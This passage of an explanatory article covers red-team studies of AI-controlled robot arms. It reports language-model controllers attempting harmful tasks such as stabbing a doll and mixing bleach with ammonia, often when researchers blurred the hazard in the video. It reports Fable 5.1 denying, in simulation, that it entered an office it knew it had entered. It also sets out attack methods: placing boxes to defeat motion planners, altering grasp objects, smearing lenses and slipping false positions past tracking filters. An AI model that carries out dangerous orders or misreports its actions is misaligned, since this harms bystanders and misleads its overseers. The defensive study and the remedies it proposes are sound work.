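Robocurve reports, in a post reproduced by ASCII, that tampering with the video raised the attempt rate to 100% for stabbing the doll, producing toxic gas and pouring water into a toaster. Antipov (2026), in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож*, reports that even the most cautious of the five models was not fully protected.

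The 97% figure is less surprising than it looks, because an image of an apple gives a model no reason to refuse a request to stab it. A person watching the same video would probably agree too. The blurred images are more revealing because they removed information without supplying a harmless explanation. A cautious controller could have stopped or asked for a better view, but the models went ahead in 88% of those trials. They appear to refuse when they detect a hazard, and seldom because the image is too unclear to rule one out.

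In RoboSpoof, the researchers edited the video and supplied the dangerous instruction, so the experiment measures how much the models rely on vision. It did not test a placed object, and it doesn't show that someone standing at the bench could get the same result. Smearing the lens might blur an object similarly, but it would probably blur much of the rest of the scene too. The attacker would also need somebody to give the dangerous order. In the bracket cell, the order is more likely to be innocent, and the danger would come from something the camera shows badly, such as a hand among the brackets.

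### Why RoboHarm's rate was higher

Two months earlier, Robocurve had run a similar experiment called RoboHarm with unedited images, and the models attempted far more of the tasks. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2, a robot model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each had 20 trials at five tasks: stabbing a doll, heating a can of compressed air on a burner, pushing a screwdriver into a toaster, putting a power bank in water, and mixing the contents of two containers labelled bleach and ammonia. These counts come from Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*:

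| Model | Trials | Safety refusals | Attempts | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 2 | 97 | 60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 34 |
| MolmoAct2 | 100 | 0 | 71 | 6 |

The widely repeated figure of 97% matches GPT-6 Astra alone. The three models together made 248 attempts in 300 trials, or 83%. News accounts also differ on refusals. *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026) reports none for Astra, but *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) gives a total of 22 for the three models, which is consistent with the two listed for Astra in the table.

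MolmoAct2 lowers the refusal rate, but it doesn't explain the gap between 83% in RoboHarm and 27% in RoboSpoof. The other two models attempted 177 of 200 tasks, or 89%. The cause must lie in the choice of models, the tasks, the wording or the scoring, and the published totals don't separate these factors. Wording is a plausible cause. Origo's *Nyugtalanító kísérlet* (2026) explains that Robocurve phrased the RoboHarm instructions so that the danger wasn't necessarily clear from the sentence and the model had to find it in the scene. In the doll task, for example, the model had to stab whatever on the table was not bread.

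The choice of tasks may matter even more. All 20 of Fable's refusals came in the doll task, and it attempted the other four tasks every time. Testing whether blurring removes refusals requires tasks that models refuse when they see clearly, so Robocurve may have picked such tasks for RoboSpoof. If it did, that selection made the 27% low. Neither percentage measures how often models accept dangerous orders in general, because RoboHarm used only one wording for each of its five tasks and RoboSpoof also had only five tasks. The comparison between clear and blurred images within RoboSpoof is more reliable than any comparison between the two experiments.

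RoboSpoof may also help answer a question that RoboHarm left open. Tom's Hardware points out that RoboHarm's doll task was the only one whose instruction named a violent act and the only one with a human-like target, so RoboHarm can't show which of these caused Fable's refusals. RoboSpoof's doll task also told the models to stab something, and they attempted it every time after the researchers tampered with the image. The violent word alone was evidently not enough to make them refuse, so the doll's appearance must have mattered, at least for the models in that experiment.

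Astra's two refusals came in the burner and power-bank tasks, so Astra and Fable must have attempted to mix the chemicals in all 40 of their trials with the labelled containers. They went ahead despite genuine labels, whereas older models had followed a false safety notice printed on a sheet of paper in most trials. Different models and tasks may explain the contrast, but a plant shouldn't assume that a model that obeys written text will also heed a warning.

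A failed attempt isn't a refusal either. MolmoAct2 scored low in RoboHarm because of poor skill. It completed only 6 of its 71 attempts, and eight days earlier it had completed none of 100 tasks in a Robocurve test of ordinary desk work. Poor skill will offer less protection as robots improve. Another 25 of the 300 trials ended because an arm overheated, and Robocurve counted 22 of those as failed attempts.

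### Errors with no attacker

Models can misread a scene even when no one is trying to mislead them. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) compared how the five latest generally available Claude models behaved in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then while controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in the written version, but in the simulation they often failed to understand their surroundings. One of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.

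The study comes from Anthropic, which makes the models, and its fellowship programme. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures and warn that the rates do not reflect real use. Still, the knife incident shows why an attack on such a robot would be hard to prove. A sticker in the simulated home also led a robot to pick up knives, and someone who saw only the result couldn't tell whether an attack had caused it.

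The model's own account may not be enough to establish what happened. In the printed-note study, the models' written reasons nearly always pointed to the note that had misled them, so those reasons would be worth logging. But Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulated runs in which, according to Bhamidipaty and colleagues, it knew or suspected that it had. An investigator would therefore still need the camera images.

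## Can ordinary objects and blocked views mislead a robot without any special pattern?

A cardboard box with no computed pattern or writing for a model to obey can still cause a collision by hiding whatever is behind it, or stop the job by sitting where the arm has to pass. This can happen even if the robot's cameras measure the box perfectly. Tang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the second effect in simulation in *Occluding the Solution Space*. Three common motion planners failed in all 4,500 attempts when five 5 cm boxes were put in chosen positions, but succeeded in 73% to 99% of attempts, depending on the planner and the scene, when five boxes were placed at random.

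### How a robot records empty space

The detector in the bracket cell finds only brackets, but the arm also has to avoid everything else on the bench. Many robots do this with an occupancy map, which divides the workspace into small cubes and marks each one as free, occupied or unknown.

For each pixel in a depth camera's image, the software draws a line from the lens out to the measured distance. It marks the cubes along the line as free and the cube at the end as occupied. Cubes behind it stay unknown because the camera can't see through the surface.

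Single readings are noisy, so the software usually combines many of them. One common method gives each cube a score

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the estimated chance that something occupies the cube, so a score of zero means even odds. Suppose each "occupied" reading adds 0.9 and each "free" reading subtracts 0.4. After ten free readings a cube scores −4.0, which means a chance of about 2%. If the worker then puts her hand there, the camera needs five images to raise the score above zero, or about a sixth of a second at 30 images a second.

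When something blocks the camera's view of a cube, the readings stop and the cube's score stays where it was. If the cube was free before someone put a box in front of it, the map still shows it as free, and a worker can reach in behind the box without changing the map. To prevent this, the software has to let old readings expire, so that a cube the camera hasn't seen lately goes back to unknown.

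### A box beside the tray

Suppose the overhead camera is 0.8 m above the bench, and somebody leaves a box 20 cm high against the side of the tray nearest the camera. The box hides a strip of the tray with the length

s = b · h / (H − h)

where H is the height of the camera, h the height of the box, and b the horizontal distance from the camera to the far side of the box. If b is 30 cm, the strip is 30 × 20 / 60 = 10 cm long. In a tray 30 cm long, that is the nearest third. A box 40 cm high would hide 30 × 40 / 40 = 30 cm, which is the whole tray.

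The hidden space behind the lower box is a wedge, 20 cm high next to the box and tapering to nothing 10 cm away. If the box is 20 cm wide, the wedge holds about 2 litres, which is enough room for a hand. The detector can't find brackets there either, so the robot may record the tray as empty while a third of the tray is still full.

A second camera at the same height, 30 cm beyond the other end of the tray, would see into the wedge from the open side. The box would hide a strip from this camera too, but that strip is on the first camera's side and visible to it, so only the inside of the box would stay unknown.

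An attacker needs a second box to block both cameras. With a 20 cm box at each end of the tray, each camera still covers the strip hidden from the other. With 40 cm boxes, neither camera can see the floor of the tray, and in the middle both miss anything less than 20 cm high. A camera directly above the tray would still see down between the boxes, so a plant might gain more by moving a camera than by adding one.

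### Treating hidden space as free or occupied

A planner has to make some assumption about unknown cubes. If it treats them as free, the arm may sweep through the wedge and hit anything there. If it treats them as occupied, the arm stays out but leaves the hidden brackets behind, and with the taller box it can't do the job at all.

Treating all unknown space as occupied is hardly practical in a tray of loose parts, because the camera sees only the upper surfaces and the gripper's fingers have to enter gaps that the camera can't fully see. Engineers therefore have to let the gripper enter some unknown space close to the target, where a hidden object could do a lot of harm.

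Much of the research on hidden space concerns vehicles, which face the same choice at higher speed. *Optimal Trajectory Planning with Collision Avoidance for Autonomous Vehicle Maneuvering* (2025) describes a cautious planner that tracks which areas the sensors haven't checked at each point of a planned path and keeps the vehicle out of them.

An attacker can also exploit this kind of caution. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, looked for planning software so conservative that an outsider can stop the vehicle without endangering it. According to UC Irvine (2022), they tested driverless cars on a university campus and found that ordinary objects beside the course, including boxes, bicycles, bins and traffic cones, could make a car halt abruptly. A sudden halt is dangerous on a road, but when a robot arm stops above a bench, the main effect is lost production.

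*BSL* (2024) describes a mobile robot that penalizes paths through blind spots instead of forbidding them, so it tends to go around them and slows down nearby. The penalty disappears once its sensors can see the area. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) reviews planners that assume there are "phantom" objects in the hidden area and avoid everywhere those objects could move. It also reviews active perception, in which the robot chooses a path partly for the view it will give. An arm with a wrist camera could likewise look behind the box before reaching there.

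These methods slow the robot down whether or not anything is hidden. In one scenario in *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023), a planner that tracked hidden areas had slowed to 1.5 m/s before another vehicle came out from behind an obstruction. The planner without tracking was still travelling at its original speed and missed the other vehicle by 0.2 m. In the bracket cell, an attacker could exploit the cautious planner just by leaving objects around, because the arm would slow down for each one.

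*Characterizing Physical Adversarial Attacks on Robot Motion Planners* (Wu, Pierazzi, Du and Brandão, 2024) covers deliberate attacks that aim to make a robot collide or halt. A "blindspot attack" exploits hidden areas so that the planner computes an apparently clear path through an obstacle it hasn't recorded. A "planner failure attack" makes small changes to the surroundings so that the planner finds no path. In *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), Szvoren, Liu and colleagues summarise that study's results as collision rates of up to 90% and failure rates of up to 95%. These maximum figures don't show how a typical attempt would turn out.

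### A correct map with no way through

A robot's planner can fail to find a route even when the robot has correctly mapped every object in the scene.

The planners that Tang and colleagues attacked pick random arm postures, discard those that would collide with something, and link the rest until they connect the start to the goal. This method can't prove that no route exists, so the software stops searching after a time limit, which was 5 seconds in these tests. A longer search might have found a way past the boxes in some of the 4,500 failures, but in a working cell a timeout still stops the job.

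Their attacker needs a view of the scene and the arm's dimensions and joint layout, which manufacturers publish, but doesn't have to run the victim's planner. The method samples 15,000 postures that the arm could safely adopt and counts how often the arm would fill each small cube of space. Postures with more room around them count for more, because planners tend to favour them. It then chooses box positions that cover the cubes with the highest counts between the start and the goal. The boxes must stay at least 10 cm from both ends, so the method can't simply block the goal itself.

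Tang and colleagues also ran Wu and colleagues' method, which finds positions by repeatedly querying a planner. The table shows planning success rates averaged over three scenes and three planners, with 500 runs for each combination.

| How the attacker chose the positions | 1 box | 3 boxes | 5 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 86% | 85% | 85% |
| By querying a planner (Wu and colleagues) | 83% | 72% | 53% |
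| By how much the arm uses each space (Tang and colleagues) | 74% | 46% | 0% |

The study gives no success rate for a scene without added boxes, so it's unclear how much harm the first random box did. Adding four more made almost no difference. On average, it took between 39 and 93 random boxes to stop a planner completely, compared with fewer than five boxes in chosen positions.

The method is also quick enough to use on site. The sampling took about 21 minutes, but an attacker can do it at home and has to do it only once for each type of arm. Choosing the positions for a new task then took just over a second, compared with at least 20 minutes per task when querying the planner.

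Five such boxes have a total volume of 625 cm³, less than a one-litre carton. But the rules for placing them don't require them to rest on anything, and the arm often passes through space well above the bench. A 5 cm box on a stand beside the tray looks much less like ordinary mess than one lying on the bench, and the stand would be an obstacle too. In a test on a real Rokae arm, the researchers fixed the boxes rigidly in place. The planner found a tight path around one box but consistently failed with three or five, and the arm safely aborted the task. The paper doesn't give the number of trials.

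Boxes that don't stop the arm can still force it into tighter spaces. In the third scene, the study's measure of clearance for one planner was 0.94 with three chosen boxes and 3.81 with three random ones. A path that tight leaves little room for other errors, so if someone has also shifted the bench marker by 30 mm, the arm may hit a box it was supposed to pass.

Robots that learn motions directly from images may respond worse than those that use an ordinary planner. With three chosen boxes, OpenVLA, the model in many of the patch tests, completed none of its simulated tasks, and π0.5, a newer VLA, completed 14%. With three random boxes, they completed 44% and 58%. When an ordinary planner finds no path, it reports failure and the arm stays where it is. The VLAs kept moving, and Tang and colleagues describe them slowing near a box, drifting into it and then swinging back and forth or getting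 stuck. The same boxes could therefore halt a line that uses an ordinary planner but cause repeated contact if a VLA controls the arm.

An attacker may prefer to slow a robot down, since a delay is less likely to prompt an investigation. *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners* (2020) showed that an adversary in the robot's surroundings could make planners that gradually refine a first guess fail or take much longer to find a path. Szvoren and colleagues delayed the journey itself, using malicious software to add a single false obstacle to a mobile robot's map where it would lengthen the route most. In a simulated warehouse, journeys took 36% longer on average. In tests with a real four-legged robot, the obstacle added about 10 seconds in a tunnel but hardly anything at a simple turn, where another route was nearly as short. A real object left at the same point should cause a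 similar detour without any tampering with the software.

### Grips that look sound

The arm may find a clear path to a bracket and still drop it, because whether a grip holds depends on friction and weight, which a camera can't measure directly. A finger slips when the force along the surface exceeds μ times the force pressing into it, where μ is the coefficient of friction. On a slanted face, this happens once the slant exceeds the angle whose tangent is μ, which is about 31° for μ = 0.6 and about 17° for μ = 0.3. A bracket with faces slanted at 20° would hold when dry but could slip with a film of oil on it, although the two might look identical to the camera.

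Many systems rate a grip by the object's shape. *Dex-Net 2.0* (2017) trained a network on 6.7 million synthetic examples to predict from a depth image how likely a grip is to succeed. On a real ABB arm, the grips the network selected worked 93% of the time on eight known objects with deliberately awkward shapes.

Two years later, *Adversarial Grasp Objects* (Wang, Tseng and colleagues, 2019) presented three algorithms for defeating this kind of prediction. They make an object harder to grip while keeping it physically similar to the original. The algorithms targeted an earlier version of Dex-Net and a gripper with two parallel jaws. IEEE Spectrum reports that the software predicted a 100% success rate for the grips it chose on altered cubes and cuboctahedrons (solids with triangular and square faces), but the actual rate was 13%.

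In *AdvGrasp*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) took grips that had already lifted an object in simulation and altered the object so that the same grips would hold it less well. One change tilts the surface under the fingers. The other moves the object's weight farther from the grip, so that gravity twists the object harder.

The second change is easy to work out for a bracket that hangs to one side of two soft fingers. Each finger can resist twisting only up to γ times its pressing force N, where γ is another friction coefficient, so the fingers hold only if

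N ≥ m · g · d / (2γ)

Here m is the bracket's mass, g is gravitational acceleration and d is the sideways distance from the grip to the bracket's centre of mass. Increasing d from 10 mm to 30 mm triples the force required. A gripper set to squeeze just hard enough for the normal part would let the altered one swing or fall.

The full *AdvGrasp* method raised the minimum gripping force for 14 of 20 objects with a two-finger gripper and for 16 of 20 with a three-finger one. The force quadrupled for a strawberry held by two fingers but fell by more than a third for a toy camel. Each alteration targets a particular grip, so the attack suits a cell that uses one stored grip for every bracket. A cell that chooses a new grip from each image might pick one that still works.

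A parts supplier could attempt this more easily than a visitor, because the altered object has to arrive as a normal part. *Beyond the Patch* describes a similar case, where a malicious object unpacked from a shipment causes a warehouse robot to grip wrongly or collide with something. A visual inspection could miss a slightly slanted face, but measuring or weighing a few parts from each batch would often reveal the change. A plant that already does this to catch manufacturing defects doesn't need a separate check for sabotage.

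A placed object can also make a good grip look bad. According to *AdvGrasp*, Alharthi and Brandão (2024) lowered a network's predicted grip quality by putting a barely visible sphere in the scene. *AdvGrasp* argues that changing the prediction need not change how the grip performs, and shows a highly rated grip that failed and a poorly rated one that worked. This objection holds if the attacker wants the robot to drop the part, but an attacker who wants to stop the line can succeed by making the robot reject every good grip.

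### Glass and polished metal

Some materials corrupt the depth image, so the map is wrong even though nothing blocks the view. Many depth cameras compare images from two lenses, and measure how far each detail shifts between them. With clear glass, most of the detail that the camera can match lies behind the glass. Refraction makes that background look closer than it is, by roughly

t · (1 − 1/n)

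where t is the thickness of the glass and n is its refractive index, about 1.5. If someone lays a solid glass block 30 mm thick on the bench, a camera looking straight down records a bump about 10 mm high. A gripper that allows 10 mm of clearance above the bump would hit the block. An empty jar has thin walls, so the camera may not record it at all. The map then marks the space inside the jar as free, which is worse than unknown, because even a cautious planner will send the arm through it.

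Mirrors cause a different error. The reflection of a lamp 40 cm above a polished plate appears 40 cm below it, so the software may record the plate and the bench beneath it as empty space. A second camera may not expose the error, because a flat mirror puts the reflection in the same place from every viewpoint. Comparing the reading with the known height of the bench would expose it, since nothing real can be below the bench's surface. This check would not catch the error with the glass block, which appears at a plausible height above the bench.

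Cameras that project their own pattern of light can also struggle with shiny parts. The surface may reflect the pattern away from the lens, leaving a hole in the depth image and unknown cubes in the map. An attacker could cause this with a strip of foil or plastic film, but a new batch of parts with a brighter finish could have the same effect.

### Attack or untidiness?

Ordinary disorder causes many failures without an attacker, such as the xArm 5's missed grips in cluttered piles. Blocked sensors also appear in routine records. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) cites a 2023 report in which Apple listed 11 occasions when something obstructed a test vehicle's sensors and the safety driver had to take over. So an operator who finds a box beside the tray has no obvious reason to suspect an attack.

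A dirty lens is harder to recognise than a box because a smear on the glass is too close to be in focus. The smear has no outline in the image and only lowers the contrast over a wide area. A depth camera then finds fewer details to match, which leaves gaps in its depth map. A language-based controller may continue anyway, as the models in RoboSpoof mostly did when researchers blurred the hazard. Dust or coolant mist can dirty a lens by accident, and a person can smear one with a thumb in a second.

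Testing the vision system alone isn't enough to show whether a robot can be misled. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) constructed inputs for driving software that scored very highly on standard measures of perception quality but still made the planner fail. With an arrangement attack, the planner could fail even when the perception score was perfect.

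Planning time may be a better clue. In the study by Tang and colleagues, two of the three planners averaged 0.45 to 0.66 seconds with random boxes and 1.7 to 3.3 seconds with three chosen boxes. Tang and colleagues report counting each failed attempt as 5 seconds, but several of the averages are too low for that, so they probably cover only the successful plans. The third planner used nearly all of its 5 seconds even in easy scenes, so its planning time would not be a clue.

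A slow or failed plan shows that the arrangement of objects hinders the arm, but not that anyone intended it. A plant could investigate by rerunning the recorded scene in simulation with the same objects in random positions. If nearly every shuffled version worked, the original arrangement was unusual. It might still be accidental, because the arm spends most of its time between the tray and the two sorting boxes, and a worker who refills the tray and empties the boxes is likely to put things down there.

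The cause matters less for keeping the cell running, because the remedy is the same. The bracket bench should hold only a tray, two boxes and a marker, so software can compare it with a reference image and pause the arm when it finds anything extra. The software should also check positions, since an attacker could block the view by moving the plant's own sorting box a few centimetres. These checks would be much harder in a kitchen, where new objects appear all day.

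If the robot pauses for every stray object, anyone can stop the line with a coffee cup, though in this cell they could probably do that already. Each pause also creates a record, provided the operator saves an image before clearing the bench. A single box beside the tray can be put down to untidiness, but if the images show a box in the same place on six night shifts, each time with the same person on duty, it is worth asking about.

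## How does a false workspace model become a wrong motion?

A false position in the workspace model can do harm only when the arm acts on it, and several stages before then can shrink or enlarge the error. The closing gripper usually corrects an error of a few millimetres, but a 50 mm error can bring a finger down on top of the part. Timing also matters, because software that rejects a sudden 50 mm jump may accept the same false position if it was there from the first image.

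### From pixels to millimetres

The handbook chapter *Visual Servoing* (Chaumette, Hutchinson and Corke, 2016) gives the projection rule that links an image to the scene. A point's sideways distance from the camera's axis, divided by its depth, equals its distance in pixels from the image centre divided by the focal length. At a fixed depth Z, an image shift of Δu pixels therefore becomes a sideways error of

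Δx = Z · Δu / f

Suppose the wrist camera has a focal length of 600 pixels and views a bracket from 0.5 m away. If the detector puts the bracket 60 pixels too far to the right, the estimated position is off by 0.5 × 60 / 600 = 0.05 m, or 50 mm.

A gripper that opens to 85 mm around a 50 mm bracket has (85 − 50) / 2 = 17.5 mm of clearance on each side, which corresponds to 21 pixels. If the error is smaller than this, both fingers still go down beside the bracket. One finger touches it first and pushes it towards the middle, so closing the gripper removes the error. If the error is between 17.5 mm and at least 67.5 mm, one finger lands on the bracket. If it is much larger, the gripper misses the bracket and closes on nothing or on a neighbouring part. The 50 mm error is therefore more likely to damage something than a 150 mm error.

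Moving the camera closer reduces only some errors. If a shift in the image stays at 60 pixels, the position error it causes shrinks to 10 mm when the camera is 0.1 m away. But if the detector has located a printed picture lying 50 mm from the bracket instead of the bracket itself, the error stays at 50 mm, and the gap between the two in the image widens to 300 pixels at that same camera distance.

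Errors in the size of a detection can be worse than errors in its position, as with the undersized marker. At 0.5 m, the bracket spans 60 pixels. If a cell estimates distance from apparent width and the detector draws the box three pixels too narrow, the software places the bracket about 26 mm too far away. A sideways shift of three pixels would cause an error of only 2.5 mm.

### Planning and control

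The planner usually passes on a false position unchanged. It can reject a target below the bench or beyond the arm's reach, but a target 50 mm to one side is still over the tray and passes both checks. Occasionally the planner enlarges the error. For example, if a false reading moves a recorded obstacle across a narrow gap, the arm may take a completely different route.

Because the controller corrects only departures from the planned path, a maintenance log that compares commanded and actual joint angles will show nothing unusual.

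### Rejecting a sudden jump

Software that tracks an object over time can remove some false readings before they reach the planner. A filter predicts where the object should be, compares each new reading with the prediction and adjusts its estimate. Many filters also have a gate, a test that discards readings too far from the prediction. For a position along one axis, the gate computes the squared normalised error

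d² = (z − p)² / σ²

where z is the new reading, p the predicted position and σ the standard deviation expected for the difference between them. With σ = 5 mm, a sudden jump of 50 mm gives d² = (50 / 5)² = 100. The usual limit is 3.84, because 95% of ordinary readings fall below it if the noise follows a normal distribution. The gate rejects anything more than about 9.8 mm from the prediction, including roughly one good reading in 20.

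A false object present from the first image causes no jump. The filter has nothing to compare it with, so it uses the false position as its starting point. If the detector later finds the real bracket 50 mm away, that reading scores 100, so the gate rejects it and the false position stays uncorrected.

A gradual change can also get through. If the reported position shifts by 2 mm per image, each step is well within the limit as long as the filter's estimate follows it. At 30 images a second, the error reaches 50 mm in less than a second.

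Gaps in the readings also weaken the gate. While the bracket is hidden, its estimated position becomes less certain, so the filter increases σ. If σ has grown to 30 mm by the time readings resume, the same 50 mm jump scores only 2.8 and passes. The software can't just keep σ small, because a worker may really have moved the bracket while it was out of view. For the same reason, many trackers start afresh after a long run of rejections, so they may accept a steady false reading if it lasts long enough, as with the card picker's two-second rule.

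### Missing and false readings in a pair of drones

Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani (2025), in *Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception*, built a framework that lets engineers study what an attack on a detector does to the robot without choosing a particular attack. They argue that such attacks affect the later stages in much the same ways, however the attacker computed them. A wrong label leaves the filter without a position reading, so its measurements become intermittent, while a box drawn in the wrong place gives it a spurious measurement. Large numbers of false boxes also slow the software down.

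The test used two small drones that had to stay 0.9 m apart, with a wheeled robot as a landmark. Each drone detected the wheeled robot and calculated its own position from the location and width of the robot's bounding box in the image. A filter combined these positions with velocity data, and its gate limit was 5.99, the two-dimensional counterpart of 3.84. The drones exchanged their positions over Wi-Fi and used them to keep formation, so an error in one drone's position could displace the other. Two robot arms that share a workspace model would have the same problem.

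The framework proves rather little. Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani derive an approximate lower bound on observability, a measure of how well the readings determine a drone's position and velocity. Compared with a drone that receives every reading, one that receives no position readings for n steps retains at least

1 / (2 + T² · n(2n + 1) / 6)

where T is the time between steps. At the test's average of 35 milliseconds per step, this is about 5% after 200 steps and 0.2% after 1,000, so the guarantee is weak over a whole flight. For the formation, they rely on earlier results to conclude that bounded errors cause bounded deviations. They leave open whether the filter itself remains stable under attack.

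The evidence comes mainly from 16 experiments, with only one drone under attack. The table shows some of them. The uncertainty figure is the filter's own estimate, added up over 1,000 steps, and is useful only for comparison.

| Effect on the attacked drone | Error in the drones' spacing | Filter's total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 m | 41 |
| 80% of position readings missing | 0.10 m | 232 |
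| 95% of position readings missing | 0.62 m | 1,985 |
| 10 false boxes, altered by up to 15% | 0.12 m | 40 |
| 10 false boxes, altered by up to 45% | 0.25 m | 46 |
| 20% of readings missing and 5 false boxes, altered by up to 75% | 0.12 m | 103 |

The formation coped well with missing readings until almost none were left. False boxes disrupted it more. In one flight, the gating and selection stage failed after about 11 seconds, which made the drones drift badly.

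The last column matters most for a workcell. Missing readings raised the filter's uncertainty more than fivefold before the spacing had doubled. False readings quadrupled the spacing error but hardly changed the uncertainty. An engineer who monitors the uncertainty would probably notice a blocked view of the tray but not a false bracket in it.

Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani produced the attack effects by hand instead of computing adversarial images, so the experiments don't show how easily an attacker could cause them. They took velocity data from a motion-capture system, which was probably more accurate than a drone's own sensors. They list a single result for each setting, so small differences between settings may mean nothing.

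### Looking once or looking continuously

A robot that looks only once carries any error in its picture all the way to the grip, whereas visual servoing can remove some errors during the approach. In the basic version that Chaumette and colleagues describe, the arm's speed is proportional to the remaining error, so the error shrinks exponentially:

e(t) = e(0) · exp(−λt)

With λ = 2 per second, a 50 mm error falls to about 7 mm after one second and 1 mm after two. But e is the error the camera measures. If the vision software reports the bracket 50 mm to the right of its true position, the arm will settle 50 mm to the right of the bracket while the measured error goes to zero.

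Morrison, Corke and Leitner (2018), in *Closing the Loop for Robotic Grasping*, compared grasping after a single look with grasping under continuous visual correction, using a Kinova arm with a depth camera on its wrist. With still objects and an accurate arm, continuous correction gave no advantage. The arm lifted 92% of household objects after a single look and 91% with continuous correction. For awkward 3D-printed shapes, the figures were 84% and 81%.

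The advantage of continuous correction appeared when the object moved or the arm's motion was inaccurate. When the researchers moved each object by at least 100 mm and turned it by at least 25° during the attempt, the arm with continuous correction still lifted 88% of the household objects and 83% of the awkwardly shaped ones. They didn't test looking once under these conditions, because the arm would have gone to the object's old position. When they added errors to the arm's motion, the success rate in the worst case fell to 38% with one look, compared with 68% for awkward shapes and 73% for household objects with continuous correction.

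In those tests the images were correct, and the fault was in the arm or in an outdated position. Visual correction is good at removing such errors, and it can also cancel some of the errors from a moved marker. A wrist camera that measures the bracket relative to the gripper doesn't need to know where the bench marker is. A fixed camera that sees both gripper and bracket misplaces them by nearly the same amount, so their measured relative position stays about right.

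Continuous correction can make a robot easier to misdirect when the image contains the deception. Someone may draw the arm along by sliding a printed picture of a bracket across the bench, whereas a robot that looks only once would go to the picture's original position. New images help only if the deception stops working from the new viewpoint, as when the patterned bottle described earlier left the wrist camera's view and the policy recovered.

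### When the robot stops looking

Even a robot that continuously corrects its motion usually has a commitment point, after which it finishes the movement without new visual information. Morrison and colleagues stopped updating the target when the gripper was about 70 mm from the object, because their depth camera couldn't measure accurately any closer.

That distance limits how much error can build up unseen. In the worst of their tests, the added motion error had a standard deviation of 15% of the distance travelled. A robot that looked once and then descended 170 mm would be off by about 25.5 mm, but over the last 70 mm the same fault adds only about 10.5 mm. Even with continuous correction, the success rate fell somewhat, and the researchers attribute that drop to this last stretch.

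Haviland, Dayoub and Corke (2020), in *Control of the Final-Phase of Closed-Loop Visual Grasping using Image-Based Visual Servoing*, tried to remove the blind stretch by steering with colour images, which remain usable at close range, whereas depth cameras generally need some distance to the object. At 25 cm, their software chooses the grip, stores distinctive details of the object and predicts where those details should appear in the image when the gripper is in position. It then steers the gripper until the details match the predicted positions.

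The software takes its target grip from the last valid depth image, then uses later images to keep the arm on target if the object moves. If the grip is bad, the later images help the arm reach it more precisely. The software commits to a grip before it commits to the motion towards it.

Haviland and colleagues divide the image into a 20 × 20 grid and keep at most one matched detail per square. They did this to spread out the matches and make the calculation reliable, but it might also hinder an attacker, because it would presumably prevent a small, busy sticker from supplying most of the matches.

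### Commitment in learned policies

Many VLAs predict a group of actions, called a chunk, and carry out several of them before processing another image. *Dynamic Execution Commitment of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied that number on a real arm running π0.5 at 30 actions a second. The table shows the average success rate across four tasks, with 20 or 30 attempts per task.

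| Actions before looking again | Time without a new image | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 s | 27.5% |
| 10 | 0.33 s | 67.9% |
| 15 | 0.50 s | 79.2% |
| 20 | 0.67 s | 73.3% |
| 13.5 on average, varied by the software | 0.45 s | 84.6% |

Looking more often did not always help. When the arm carried out only five actions between looks, it also needed far more steps to finish, perhaps because successive plans conflicted and it kept changing course. In simulation, however, success on most groups of tasks fell below 80% when the robot carried out more than 15 actions without looking.

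The last row is their own method, which generates eight possible chunks and measures how well they agree. It then recomputes each action in the chosen chunk while holding some of the others fixed, and the arm carries out actions only up to the first one that changes too much. The arm tends to carry out long movements through open space and short ones near contact.

This method is poorly suited to detecting that a robot has been deceived. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can't identify a wrong prediction that the model makes consistently, which is what an effective patch is designed to produce. Their tests with degraded images also suggest this weakness, although they involved no attacker. Under heavy blur, the simulated success rate fell from 98.1% to 66.0%, but the average commitment shortened only from 9.7 actions to 8.1.

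The arm can also block its own view. In one real failure, the gripper completely hid the rim of a mug from the overhead camera just as it was about to close. This may help an attacker who needs a false position to last until the grip, because the camera can't see the object well enough to correct the error at the last moment.

### What touch can reveal

Contact gives the robot information that doesn't come from the image. If a finger lands on a bracket because of the 50 mm error, the force rises before the gripper reaches its planned depth. If the gripper misses, its fingers close all the way. If it picks up the wrong part, the gap between the fingers and the part's weight may not match the expected values.

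The software has to treat these signs as evidence that the stored position was wrong. Morrison and colleagues used force feedback to stop the arm's descent after a collision, but the gripper then closed and lifted as usual, which is sensible in a grasping experiment. In a working cell, however, an unexpected contact is a good reason to discard the stored position and look again, preferably from another angle, because retrying from the same picture will probably fail in the same way.

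Touch reveals an error only after contact, which may be too late to prevent harm if the object is a hand. It also misses errors that cause no unexpected contact. If someone has swapped the labels on the two sorting boxes and the robot relies on them, the robot can grip each bracket correctly and still release it above the wrong box.

### How errors build up in a VLA

A wrong action changes what the robot sees next, so its effect remains after the cause is removed. Suppose each of a VLA's actions is off by 2 mm. If the errors point in random directions, they partly cancel, and after 40 actions the arm is typically about 2 × √40 = 13 mm off course, within the 17.5 mm clearance. If they all point the same way, the arm ends up 80 mm off.

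Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, tested how well a simulated robot could recover after an attack. They added a computed patch to the camera images of OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA, and removed it a set time after it began to change the robot's actions clearly more than a random patch would. The policy then continued with clean images and the same number of remaining steps as in the comparison runs.

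For comparison, the researchers disturbed other runs with a random patch or with action errors as large as those caused by the computed patch. The action errors pointed either in a new random direction each time or in one fixed direction throughout. The table shows how often the robot completed a long task under these disturbances. Without them, it completed the task in every run used in this comparison.

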